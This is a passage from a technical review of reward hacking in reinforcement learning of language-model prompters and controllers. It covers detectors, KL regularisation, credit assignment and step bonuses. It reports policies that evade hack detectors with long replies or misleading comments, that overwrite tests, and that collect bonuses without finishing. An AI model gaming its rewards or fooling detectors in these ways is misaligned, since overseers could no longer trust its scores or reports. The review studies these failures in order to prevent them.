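Policies seem to find weaknesses in detectors. In the benchmark's runs that ended in hacking, the detectors became less accurate as training went on. In one run, the replies grew much longer, and the judge was worse at spotting hacks in long replies. In another, the code filled with comments that misdescribed it. There are too few runs to rule out explanations other than evasion, but the tutors that had students repeat the answer aloud also exploited a weakness in a judge.

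The safest detector to use when training a prompter is one that checks what the worker did. A record of edited files gives the same result however the prompter phrased its request, whereas with a judge that looks for suspicious instructions in prompts, the prompter is rewarded for any wording the judge misses. It is better still for developers to keep the tests where the worker can't change them, because this prevents the worker from editing them, while a detector only reduces the reward for doing so.

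### Limiting how the policy changes

A KL penalty needs no detector. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a KL penalty and two alternatives in the `run_tests` environment in October 2026. One alternative is inoculation prompting, in which developers use the system prompt to invite the model to exploit the loophole during training and remove the invitation afterwards.

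The other is their own method, persona-preserving regularisation. It trains the model under one system prompt, $s_{\text{train}}$, and applies a KL penalty under another, $s_0$, the model's default with no added instructions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta;\, s_{\text{train}}) + w\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\right].$$

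Training minimizes this sum. The first term is the ordinary training loss, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can change under the training prompt as long as its default behaviour stays much the same. The table gives the range of results under four system prompts, one of which forbids hacking.

| Training | Problems solved | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
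| None | 37.3–43.3% | 0% |
| GRPO alone | 43.3–45.4% | 41.8–54.7% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 38.9–42.0% | 0% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 37.8–40.0% | 23.3–45.1% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 42.7–45.1% | 0–0.2% |

Both kinds of KL penalty clearly reduce hacking by a large amount, but the difference in skill between them is less certain. The new method's solve rate was 3 to 5 points higher, but repeated runs varied by up to about 4 points, and Zhao and colleagues report only one strength for each penalty. A weaker ordinary penalty might have prevented hacking with less loss of skill. In *Wrong the Same Way*, a strong penalty reduced accuracy by 15.7 points when each question had its own wrong answer.

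The new method also has to be applied before the policy finds the exploit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the method makes hacks rarer in every context, so reinforcement learning has fewer chances to reward one. When they taught hacking directly through examples, the method mostly confined hacking to the training prompt rather than removing it. Qwen3-4B hacked in 74% of cases under that prompt and 11% under others, compared with about 69% under both kinds of prompt without the method.

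None of this work trained a prompter, though developers could try the same approach by keeping its prompts for unrelated tasks close to the originals. Telling the model not to hack is simpler, and may work better for a frozen worker than it did in these experiments. After training with GRPO alone, the model hacked in 53.6% of cases even when told not to, but a frozen worker hasn't had that training and may obey.

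### A second scorer for evaluation

A second scorer that plays no part in training can reveal that a policy has learned an exploit, though it can't prevent the policy from learning it. In Countdown-Code, the test results kept improving while the number of puzzles solved collapsed, and only the true reward, which was withheld from training, showed the drop.

The second scorer must miss different errors than the first. Hidden tests help against a prompter that has the worker copy expected values from the visible tests, but not if both sets contain only lists that are already sorted. For judge models, using a different model family, as the TutorRL evaluation does, is a start, but judges from both families may still reward the same confident tone.

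Researchers should also investigate a gap between the scorers before calling it hacking. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a genuine attempt at a solution can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary bug. For a prompting policy, one useful check is to delete the instructions in a high-scoring prompt one at a time and rerun both scorers. An instruction that raises only the training score is suspect, and those that do so on many tasks should be checked first.

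The second scorer becomes less independent each time developers use it to choose between versions of a policy. Someone who trains fifty prompters and keeps the one with the best evaluation score has optimised against that scorer too, even though no gradient came from it. A third set of tests, run once on the chosen prompter, gives a fairer estimate of its performance.

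## What one reward per episode teaches about earlier steps

A policy trained only on terminal rewards gets one number per episode, even if the scorer never makes mistakes. Training has to turn that number into a separate change for every step, a problem known as credit assignment. GRPO gives every step the advantage of the whole episode. In a successful repair, the step that found the fault therefore gets the same credit as a step that did nothing or a step that nearly ruined the patch.

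### How a useless step gains credit

Suppose the `median` controller has a sixth operation, `search`, which looks for the bug on a programming forum. The worker's patch for this bug passes the hidden tests half the time, with or without the search results. The controller makes four attempts.

| Episode | Operations | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search, draft, submit | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | draft, submit | 0 | −0.5 |
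| 3 | search, draft, submit | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | draft, submit | 0 | −0.5 |

The update makes `search` more likely because both episodes that used it happened to succeed and the other two happened to fail. When two of the four episodes use `search`, luck makes it more likely in 31% of groups, less likely in another 31%, and leaves it unchanged in the rest. These changes cancel over many groups, so `search` gets zero credit on average, which is correct because it has no effect on success.

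In the plain policy gradient, giving every step equal credit is noisy but not biased, which descriptions of the problem often leave out. *InT* (2026) warns that steps with no role in a solution may become more likely, while correct steps followed by a later mistake may become less likely. *GEAR* (2026) adds that a success can reinforce harmful actions. Both are right about any single group, but the noise averages out over enough episodes.

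It can take many episodes to learn that a step is harmful. Suppose a step lowers the success rate from 60% to 50%. If two of the four episodes in a group contain it, the update makes the step less likely in 39% of groups and more likely in 24%. A forty-step episode contains many such steps, and they all share one score. *InT* reports that with hundreds of steps the noise can overwhelm the signal.

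A habit that starts by chance can also last. Once nearly every episode begins with `search`, few episodes without it remain to show that it is useless. If all four episodes begin with `search`, their advantages add up to zero and the probability of `search` doesn't change. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies similar habits, where an irrelevant feature of a question makes an agent more likely to call a tool. An agent can search the web during a maths problem, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so a reward for the answer alone doesn't discourage the search.

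Wasted steps can do harm. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) finds that failed actions left in an agent's history make it less likely to succeed afterwards, and argues that outcome-only training ignores this effect. That slightly overstates the problem, because if failed actions lower the success rate, the final reward does discourage them on average, though the difference is small and takes many episodes to show. *C3* (2026) reports something similar in multi-turn training, where unwanted behaviours became rarer even though the tokens that produced them still received positive credit.

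### Dividing the credit

Some methods keep the terminal reward and change only how they divide it among the steps. The traditional tool is a critic, a learned model that predicts the final score from the current state. If $V_t$ is its prediction before step $t$, then $\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$ is how much the step changed the outlook, with the actual score taking the place of $V_{t+1}$ at the last step. The turn-level part of Ren and colleagues' method gives turn $t$ the credit

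$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, here sets how much later changes count.

In the five-step `median` repair from the start, suppose the critic predicts 0.4 before `inspect`, 0.5 after it, 0.3 after the faulty `draft`, 0.6 after `test` and 0.9 after `revise`. The final score is 1. With $\lambda = 0$, the five steps get +0.1, −0.2, +0.3, +0.3 and +0.1, so the faulty draft gets negative credit even though the episode succeeded. With $\lambda = 1$, each step gets the final score minus the prediction before it, which gives 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, so the faulty draft gets positive credit. A low $\lambda$ reduces noise but relies more on the critic being right.

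Ren and colleagues chose whole turns as the unit because the critic's predictions changed mostly between turns. In 2,048 episodes of a search agent, differences between turns made up a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions within an episode. This does not show whether the predictions were correct.

Another approach tests a step directly. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model compares successes with failures and picks out a segment that may have mattered. The software then runs new continuations from before and after that segment, and the segment's credit is the difference in success rate. For a prompting policy, every continuation requires more paid calls to the worker. *TRACER* (2026) trains a policy to decide how much of each tool's output to keep. It instead uses a learned model to predict what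 would have happened if one decision had been different.

The April 2026 survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* counts 56 core methods of credit assignment for language models. Better credit assignment speeds up learning, but it doesn't correct a misspecified reward. A critic trained on test results would learn that overwriting the test file raises the expected reward, and would credit that step.

### Groups that teach nothing

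The policy learns nothing from a group of episodes with equal scores, even if the episodes are very different. For example, four failed repairs might include one nearly correct patch and three useless ones, and four successful repairs might take anywhere from five to forty steps.

Such ties are common. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model attempt each of 37,970 maths problems eight times. On 51.4% of the problems, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. *EP-GRPO* (2026) counted ties during training on another set of maths problems. They rose from 53.6% of steps early in the run to 61.8% late in the run, presumably because the model came to solve more of the problems every time.

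Developers can filter out problems that are too easy or too hard before training starts, but the filter goes out of date as the policy improves. They can also discard tied groups and generate more until the batch is full, as the algorithm DAPO does, but this spends compute on attempts they don't use. Koyluoglu's method predicts which problems will produce mixed results before generating the training attempts. It sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. During training it estimates how much the scores vary within a group for each bin, and it draws problems mostly from the bins with the highest estimates. The estimates for bins it hasn't used for a while become more uncertain, so it tries those bins again.

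The untrained model scored 37.5% on held-out problems. Training on randomly chosen problems raised this to 41.6% at best, and Koyluoglu's method raised it to 42.9%. Filtering the problems once before training recovered between half and two-thirds of the method's extra gain over random selection, and DAPO needed about twice as many attempts to match the method's accuracy. Changing how problems are chosen doesn't help with a problem that the policy never solves.

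Seeking out mixed results may have a drawback for a prompting policy. A bug that the worker can't fix scores zero every time until some prompt exploits the scorer. Its scores then vary, so a method like Koyluoglu's would start to choose such bugs more often.

Graded scores make ties rarer. The RLPE prompter's ten-question score can take eleven values instead of two. The final quality score in HarnessMDP, the only reward its controller received, is also graded.

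### A controller trained on final quality alone

Yi and Song trained their seven-operation controller offline, which means from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Some recordings came from the original software around the worker and others from a version that tried out more varied sequences. Each episode's advantage $A$ is its final quality minus the average for the same task, and its weight is

$$w = e^{A/\beta},$$

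where a smaller $\beta$ favours the best episodes more strongly. The controller learns to imitate the recorded choices, with each episode counting in proportion to its weight. Every choice within an episode has the same weight. The weights are never negative, so the controller imitates even bad episodes a little, and it can't learn a strategy that no recording contains.

Yi and Song derive how this weighting changes any feature of behaviour. Let $\Psi$ be 1 for episodes that contain a check and 0 for the others. The weighting changes the share of episodes with a check by

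$$\Delta\Psi = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, \Psi)}{\mathbb{E}[w]} .$$

The share rises if episodes with a check tend to have higher weights, whether or not the checks helped. In the four `search` episodes above, with $\beta = 0.5$, each success is weighted $e^{1} = 2.72$ and each failure $e^{-1} = 0.37$, so the weighted share of episodes that use `search` rises from 50% to 88%. If the controller were still making new attempts, later groups would include episodes that break the coincidence between `search` and success, but offline training reuses the same four episodes on every pass. A larger set of recordings makes such coincidences less likely but can't correct the ones it contains.

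Comparing episodes only within a task removes one kind of false correlation. Suppose two attempts at an easy bug both score 1 without a check, while on a hard bug an attempt with a check scores 0.4 and one without scores 0.2. Across all four attempts, checking correlates with lower scores because the controller checked only on the hard bug. But the weights are set by comparing attempts at the same bug, and on the hard bug the attempt with a check scored higher.

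The formula describes the weighted recordings, so Yi and Song measured the trained controller separately. They ran 180 episodes in each of eight settings, with 20 unseen tasks per setting. The table shows the change in average score, in points, from the original software. "Imitation" copies the recordings without weights, and "forced checking" requires a check before every submission.

| Setting | Trained controller | Imitation | Forced checking | Trained controller's episodes with a check |
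|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail (adapted) | +18.2 | +8.2 | +0.1 | 17.2% |
| DB-Bench (adapted) | +13.2 | +5.8 | −0.5 | 16.7% |
| Coding | +10.0 | −8.3 | 0.0 | 17.8% |
| Planning | +2.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 6.7% |
| Knowledge work | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 5.6% |
| Research | −0.3 | −4.2 | −0.2 | 13.9% |
| Long memory | −0.3 | −5.8 | 0.0 | 10.0% |
| Multi-tool | −1.3 | −6.8 | +0.3 | 8.9% |

Across the last six settings, the number of episodes with a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080, though no reward was given specifically for checking. Forcing a check every time never gained more than 0.3 points. Yi and Song conclude that the trained controller had learned when checking and revising are worthwhile.

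The τ-bench figures don't fully support that. Only 17.2% of the trained controller's episodes contained a check, so even if every check had turned a score of 0 into a 1, the average would have risen by 17.2 points, less than the 18.2 it gained. Some of the improvement must have come from other choices, and unweighted imitation produced 8.2 points of it.

The coding result is also hard to interpret. The original coding score was already close to its maximum, so Yi and Song report the gain under a recalibrated score whose criteria include testing and checking. The share of coding episodes with a test before submission rose by 10 points, so the new score may partly have rewarded the tests themselves. Forced checking added nothing, which suggests that a check alone had little value.

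In the research setting, the controller learned to submit too early. The share of early submissions rose from 0% to 25%, while the average score fell by only 0.3 points. A score that hardly depends on the extra work does little to reinforce it. The share of early submissions depends on how the detector defines "early". With a stricter threshold, the detector also classed every research episode from the original software as early, and an apparent loss of 2.6 points in task success became a gain of 9.6.

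The same scoring procedure produced both the training reward and the evaluation scores. Outside coding, it relied partly on rubrics applied without a reference answer. A controller that had learned only to score well on the rubrics would show the same gains as one that had learned to do the tasks better. The two adapted benchmarks also used this procedure instead of their official scoring, so the 18.2 points can't be compared with published τ-bench results.

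A controller learns even less from one score per episode when it has many options and few attempts. The controllers in *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* chose among 729 configurations. On tool-use tasks with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the worker, the controller trained with REINFORCE succeeded in 62% of episodes, and random choice succeeded in 64%. A single fixed configuration, with worked examples selected by an automatic search, succeeded in 96%. With 300 episodes instead of 60, the trained controllers still succeeded in only 61% to 65%. They learned about each configuration separately, so when one that used step-by-step verification succeeded, they learned nothing about the 242 others that also used it.

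### When a cost makes quitting pay

Terminal-only reward doesn't distinguish a quick success from a slow one, so designers often subtract a penalty for steps, tokens or time, but this can make it better to give up. Suppose a repair scores 1 for success minus 0.02 per step, and a controller facing a hard bug has a 10% chance of fixing it in ten more steps. Continuing adds 0.1 to the expected score for the chance of success and subtracts 0.2 for the steps, so the controller does better to submit a patch that it expects to fail. That is the right decision if saving a step is really worth a fiftieth of a repair, but if the designers picked 0.02 because it looked small, they have trained the controller to abandon hard bugs without good reason.

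The version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation exaggerates small penalties. If four successful repairs score 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 after penalties, the last gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a failed repair would get among three successes.

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran into the quitting problem while training ACTS, the controller described in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*. ACTS guides a frozen reasoning model under a limit on thinking tokens. At each step it picks one of seven strategies, such as `explore`, `check` or `conclude`, and writes the opening words of the next step, for example "Wait, let me verify".

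Let $b_T$ be the fraction of the budget left at the end, which is negative if the model has overspent. A simple reward would be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for overspending. Xia and colleagues point out that the controller could then avoid the penalty by stopping early on questions it hadn't solved. Their repaired reward also penalises a wrong answer that leaves budget unused:

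$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha \min(b_T, 0) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\alpha\,|b_T| & \text{if it is wrong,} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. They apply no penalty within 10% of the budget, a margin that doesn't affect the following cases.

Suppose a model has used 2,000 tokens of a 10,000-token budget on a hard question. If the controller stops now, the answer will be wrong. If it continues, the model will finish at 14,000 tokens with a 15% chance of being right. Exceeding the budget by 40% reduces the reward by 0.2, so continuing has an expected reward of $0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times (-0.2) = -0.05$ under both rewards. Stopping gives 0 under the simple reward, so the controller should stop, but it gives $-0.5 \times 0.8 = -0.4$ under the repaired reward, so there the controller should continue.

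If the model can't solve a question, the simple reward is 0 whether the controller stops at 2,000 tokens or at 10,000. The repaired reward is −0.4 for stopping at 2,000 and 0 for stopping at 10,000, so the controller gets a higher reward by continuing for another 8,000 useless tokens.

The second case is part of a wider effect, which is that the repaired reward encourages the controller to use its whole budget. If the controller stops with a fraction $b$ of the budget left and its answer has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected reward is $q - 0.5\,(1-q)\,b$. Using the rest of the budget removes the second term. Outside the 10% margin, stopping early is therefore worthwhile only if the answer is certain to be right or further thinking would make it worse.

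Xia and colleagues compared the two rewards on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that the model attempted five times each. The controller had learned to imitate annotated solutions before reinforcement learning. Each entry gives the accuracy, with the tokens used in brackets.

| Budget | Before reinforcement learning | Simple reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | 31.3% (3,248) | 31.3% (3,033) | 29.3% (3,366) |
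| 4,998 | 38.0% (5,403) | 38.0% (4,549) | 42.7% (5,451) |
| 7,498 | 52.0% (7,238) | 42.7% (5,463) | 51.3% (6,711) |
| 9,997 | 56.7% (8,693) | 46.7% (5,550) | 60.0% (8,200) |
| 12,497 | 59.3% (10,174) | 42.0% (5,814) | 58.0% (10,012) |

With the simple reward, the controller learned to stop after roughly 5,500 tokens even when it had a much larger budget. At the largest budget, its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 42.0%. The repaired reward prevented this, but accuracy stayed close to that of imitation alone. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

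Applying the step penalty only to successful episodes would also remove the incentive to quit. If wrong answers always scored 0, continuing on the hard question would have an expected reward of $0.15 \times 0.8 = 0.12$, and the policy would gain nothing by using up the budget on the unsolvable question. The code-repair reward of Asawa and colleagues works this way, but it does nothing to shorten failed attempts, so it needs its fixed limit on steps.

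### Adding information instead of reward

A terminal score is a poor guide even for a policy that acts only once per episode. The prompter that Sayana and colleagues trained at Google writes prompts several hundred words long, and a score of 0.7 doesn't show which sentence helped. They gave the prompter more text as input and kept the reward unchanged.

In this method, a separate feedback model compares the worker's replies with the correct answers and describes the errors in words. A buffer stores earlier prompts with their critiques and scores. At each training step, the prompter receives a sample from the buffer before it writes new candidates. Every candidate that scores within $\epsilon$ of the best in its batch is then added to the buffer. The critiques affect what the prompter writes, but only the score determines the advantage.

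Dyck Languages, a task from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, involves finding the first mistake in a step-by-step record of matching brackets. With the buffer, the score levelled off after 102 training steps instead of 195. On Disambiguation QA, which involves identifying what a pronoun refers to, it levelled off after 75 steps instead of 180. These figures count training steps, not model calls, and the feedback model adds calls at every step. Final accuracy rose by less than three points on each task, from 88.7% to 91.3% on Dyck Languages and from 62.5% to 65.4% on Disambiguation QA.

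The prompter's gains over the starting prompt were much larger. The worker was Gemini 2.5 Flash. One comparison is GEPA, the text-based search that Biddulph and Carroll used.

| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | Trained prompter | Buffer used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disambiguation QA | 57.1% | 63.9% | 65.4% | yes |
| Dyck Languages | 63.3% | 79.2% | 91.3% | yes |
| Web of Lies | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90.1% | no |
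| τ-bench Retail (simplified) | 73.9% | 82.6% | 91.3% | no |
| τ-bench Airline (simplified) | 65.3% | 79.2% | 83.3% | no |

Dyck Languages and Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, had fewer than 50 evaluation examples each, and Disambiguation QA had fewer still. Each example changes accuracy by more than two percentage points, so the small gains in final accuracy from the buffer could easily be chance. The prompter's lead over GEPA on Disambiguation QA isn't statistically significant either. The largest gain, on Web of Lies, came without the buffer, so most of the improvement can't be due to the critiques. The simplified τ-bench tasks give the worker all the customer's information at the start and leave out the conversation.

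The Dyck prompts show what the prompter learned. The first prompt tells the worker to act as an expert and check the record. The final one tells it to work through the original brackets itself, without relying on the characters named in the record, and to compare the results step by step. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 28 points, but the larger Pro model gained only 7.5 points and the smaller Flash-Lite only 5.

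Critiques earn no reward, so they can't make a bad prompt score better than a good one, but they can still distort training by influencing which prompts the policy tries. When a worker's reply fails by bad luck, a feedback model asked to explain the failure will probably give a plausible cause, and the prompter then adds an instruction to fix a problem that never existed. This is the same kind of coincidence as the `search` example, but with a written explanation to support it. The rule for filling the buffer adds to the risk because the best-scoring prompts in a batch are often the luckiest. If the critiques repeatedly point to the wrong cause, the prompter may also stop trying other strategies, which the score then can't reinforce.

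Prompt search relies much more heavily on critiques, and work on it has found such problems. *STEVE* (2026) reports that critiques of failures improved the prompt, while critiques of correct replies acted like random changes to it. But repeated rounds on the hardest cases eventually lowered accuracy, because the prompts accumulated narrow instructions that caused errors on easier problems. Some of these search methods call their critiques "textual gradients", as if each one pointed towards a better prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods often help, but that the comparison with gradients doesn't explain how they behave.

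Critiques can also help a prompter find exploits. A critique may show at once that the scorer rejects correct answers for their format, or that it accepts a certain phrase as proof. GEPA, which also works from written feedback, found such flaws in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments. The critiques in Sayana and colleagues' buffer come with the training questions and their correct answers, so a prompter could copy the answers, the same shortcut that RLPE's traces allow. Testing on separate questions, as Sayana and colleagues did, would reveal copied answers, but exploiting a flaw in the scorer would raise both training and test scores.

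## Step bonuses and how controllers learn to collect them

Step bonuses change the reward, unlike better credit assignment and written critiques. Designers can add them for steps that usually help, such as running the tests, so that the reward arrives soon after the step. But the policy gradient makes any behaviour that earns a bonus more likely, whether or not it helps with the task. In their 1998 textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warned that an agent rewarded for subgoals might reach them "without achieving the real goal".

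### How a bonus becomes a goal

Suppose the designers of the `median` controller again give a reward of 0.1 for every use of `test`, and now limit each episode to 20 steps. Four attempts might go as follows.

| Episode | Bug fixed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| inspect, draft, test, revise, submit | yes | 1.1 | −0.325 |
| the same repair with 15 extra tests before submitting | yes | 2.6 | +1.175 |
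| test, 20 times | no | 2.0 | +0.575 |
| draft, submit | no | 0 | −1.425 |

The update makes the clean repair less likely and makes an episode that fixes nothing more likely.

A repeatable bonus also delays the ending. Once the code works, submitting it earns $R$. Collecting a bonus $b$ first and submitting one step later earns $b + \gamma R$, so waiting is worthwhile whenever

$$b > (1-\gamma)\,R .$$

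With $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models, any positive bonus is enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 for success, a bonus of 0.02 is enough.

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that did not finish the race but scored well by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared.

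In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse why a small reward for a useful step can outweigh a large reward for the goal. Their example has three states. In the first, the agent receives no reward and has a small chance $\epsilon$ of moving to the second at each step. The second state gives a reward of $-1$ per step, and the agent can stay there or continue to the third, which gives a reward of $M$ and returns the agent to the start. Visiting the second state is worthwhile only because it leads to the third.

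Let $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$. An agent that keeps going round averages 0.97 per step, and one that stops in the second state averages −1. Suppose a designer who values the second state gives a reward of 5 for being there, a twentieth of the main reward. Staying there, the worst possible policy under the true reward, then becomes the best policy under the new one, averaging 5 per step compared with 1.03 for going round.

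Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in their example no matter how slightly the designer confuses a state's own reward with the rewards it leads to, provided that $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. The theorem covers only these three states and an agent that never stops. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever an agent can rarely revisit the goal but can easily repeat a step towards it. A code-repair controller fits that description because it can submit only once but can test many times, though its step limit caps how much reward it can collect.

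They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In real treatment, patients practice resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. An AI therapist rewarded for each success could keep asking patients to resist for only a minute, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop.

### Paying for progress and ignoring retreat

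Designers often try to avoid this problem by rewarding measured progress instead of particular actions. That fails if the policy can undo the progress without a penalty and then make it again.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Circles of a certain size are also physically stable on a bicycle, so the agent had a second reason to prefer them. (Marklund and colleagues retell the story with the bicycle circling the goal.)

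Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns one point for each metre it gets closer. If it rides in a circle of radius 30 metres around the start, its distance from the goal varies between 970 and 1,030 metres. On each lap it earns 60 points while approaching the goal and loses none while moving away. After 17 laps it has earned 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 it would get for riding straight to the goal.

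If the agent also lost a point for each metre it moved away, every lap would add up to zero. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to rewards that lack this balance. Their potential-based shaping is the general fix. DeepMind (2020) also warns that shaping rewards of any other form can change which policy is best.

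### A small controller over a frozen code model

In 2026, two Stanford students tested step bonuses on a controller much like the `median` one. The worker was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and the controller was a network with 6,729 parameters. Each episode began with a faulty Python program from HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems with extensive tests, and lasted at most 20 steps.

The controller had eight actions. Five called the worker: `edit_minimal`, `edit_refactor`, `gen_test`, `critique` and `revise`. The other three, `inspect`, `run_tests` and `terminate`, did not. The controller's input was 30 numbers, including the count of failing tests, the last three actions and the step number, and contained no code.

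The students compared three rewards. The sparse reward was 1 if the controller chose `terminate` when the program passed all the visible tests, and 0 otherwise. The cost-aware reward also subtracted 0.1 for every 2,500 tokens and 0.01 for every test call, all at the end of the episode. The shaped reward added eight step terms to the sparse reward.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
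| Fewer failing tests, for each test | +0.05 |
| New valid test | +0.05 |
| New test that catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Terminating without testing | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Generating redundant tests | −0.02 |

Five controllers were trained on each reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that uses a critic and limits how far each update can move the policy. The next table gives success on 29 held-out problems. Each score is an interquartile mean, which here is the average of the five runs after dropping the best and the worst.

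| Method | Success | 95% interval | Worker calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0.736 | 0.690–0.782 | 4.84 |
| Cost-aware reward | 0.782 | 0.713–0.864 | 3.42 |
| Shaped reward | 0.000 | 0.000–0.000 | 9.04 |
| Random actions | 0.483 | 0.425–0.644 | 3.17 |
| Hand-written loop | 0.724 | not meaningful | 1.56 |
| Worker alone | 0.793 | 0.759–0.862 | 1.00 |

All five controllers trained on the shaped reward scored zero. Late in training, `run_tests` made up 31% of their actions, compared with 8% for the cost-aware controllers, and `terminate` made up 4%, compared with 19%. Their episodes averaged 14.5 steps, compared with 5.2 for the cost-aware controllers.

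Around the ninth of 62 updates, four of the five controllers solved 80% to 90% of a ten-problem sample. Three of them had fallen to zero by update 19 and the fourth by update 29, and none recovered. The fifth never solved anything. The early versions of the four were about as good as the controllers trained on the other rewards, but a developer who tracked only the shaped reward would have had no reason to keep them.

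### What twenty steps can earn

The published values show how much reward a controller could collect without ever choosing `terminate`. The figures below assume that the bonuses are summed and that later rewards are not discounted.

| Behaviour over 20 steps | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Alternating edits and test runs | 0.20 |
| Writing a valid new test every other step | 0.50 |
| The same, if every test also catches the bug | 1.50 |
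| Writing a bug-catching test at every step, less the charge for repetition | 2.62 |

The reward for finishing is 1, so a controller can exceed it this way only if it keeps finding tests that expose the bug. If the program also counted those tests as redundant, the last total could drop as low as 2.22.

The controller could also collect repeated bonuses when progress is undone and then made again. The table of bonuses gives 0.05 for each test that stops failing but has no penalty for a test that starts to fail. If one edit breaks ten tests and the next repairs them, the controller gains 0.50, and two such rounds match the reward for finishing. The controller has no action for breaking code on purpose, but it can keep requesting edits from a worker that sometimes makes mistakes.

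Neither calculation explains the extra test runs. Even in a full 20-step episode, 31% of steps is only about six test runs, which could add at most 0.12 to the reward directly. The students also saw episodes with repeated test runs, some of which earned nothing because the bonus requires a new edit each time. They had added this requirement because an earlier version rewarded every test run after an edit, but the controllers still collapsed in all five training runs.

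The totals also can't explain why the controllers didn't finish at all. A controller that collects bonuses for 19 steps and terminates on the twentieth with working code keeps every bonus and earns 1 more. The step number was among its inputs, so it could have learned to do this. The best policy under these bonuses therefore delays finishing but still finishes when it can.

Training may have taught the controller to avoid `terminate` altogether instead of delaying it until the last step. In the middle of an episode, `terminate` gives up all later bonuses, earns nothing if the code is still broken, and incurs a 0.05 penalty if the controller hasn't tested. Each of these makes `terminate` less likely at most steps, and because all steps share the same small set of weights, it may also have become less likely at the last one.

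The way the students evaluated the controllers probably explains the exact zeros. If 4% of actions are `terminate` and episodes average 14.5 steps, about half of the training episodes still ended with that action. (The students write that most episodes ran into the step limit, which doesn't fit these figures well.) During training, the controller sampled actions according to their probabilities, but evaluation was deterministic, presumably taking the most likely action each time, so an action with a probability of around 4% would never occur. The same controllers might have solved some problems if the students had also sampled actions during evaluation.

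The students didn't remove the eight terms one at a time, so it is unclear which ones caused the collapse, or whether it took several together. Logging how much each term added to the reward in each episode would have narrowed this down. Yang and colleagues argue that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. The failed fix is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that all dense rewards fail. The students point to designs that avoid the problem, such as Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good steps only in successful episodes, and SWE-PRM, which flags loops and failures to stop but isn't used for training.

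### Did sparse reward freeze the controller?

The students also conclude that the sparse reward hardly changed their controller. Their main evidence is the KL divergence between the policy before and after each update, which averaged 0.0000019 over the last five updates, about 1/8,000 of a threshold of 0.015.

The same measurement for the shaped reward is 0.0000021, even though the controllers trained with that reward changed so much that they no longer solved any problem. Because the measurement is equally small for both rewards, it can't show that only one set of controllers froze.

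The KL divergence is so small because the students measured it late in the run. They lowered the learning rate steadily to zero, so every policy had nearly stopped changing by the end. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the step size, so this schedule alone would make the late figure about a hundred times smaller than the average for the whole run. The students report a ratio of about 50. PPO uses the threshold to cut short updates that are too large, not as a target.

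Their other evidence is that the sparse controller's choices stayed close to random. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was 94.7% of the maximum, but the shaped controllers' entropy was 88.5%, which also seems close to random. When evaluation always takes the most likely action, a slight preference is enough to determine what the controller does. The sparse controllers solved far more problems than random actions did, 0.736 compared with 0.483. On QuixBugs, an easier set of programs, the sparse controllers' choices were even closer to random, yet four of the five solved every held-out problem.

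The evidence does support slow learning, since about 4,000 steps at six steps per episode gave each sparse controller only some 600 scores to learn from. The cost-aware reward may have helped by distinguishing wasteful failures from less wasteful ones, but its advantage of 4.6 points is little more than one problem out of 29, and the intervals overlap.

### What the controllers were worth

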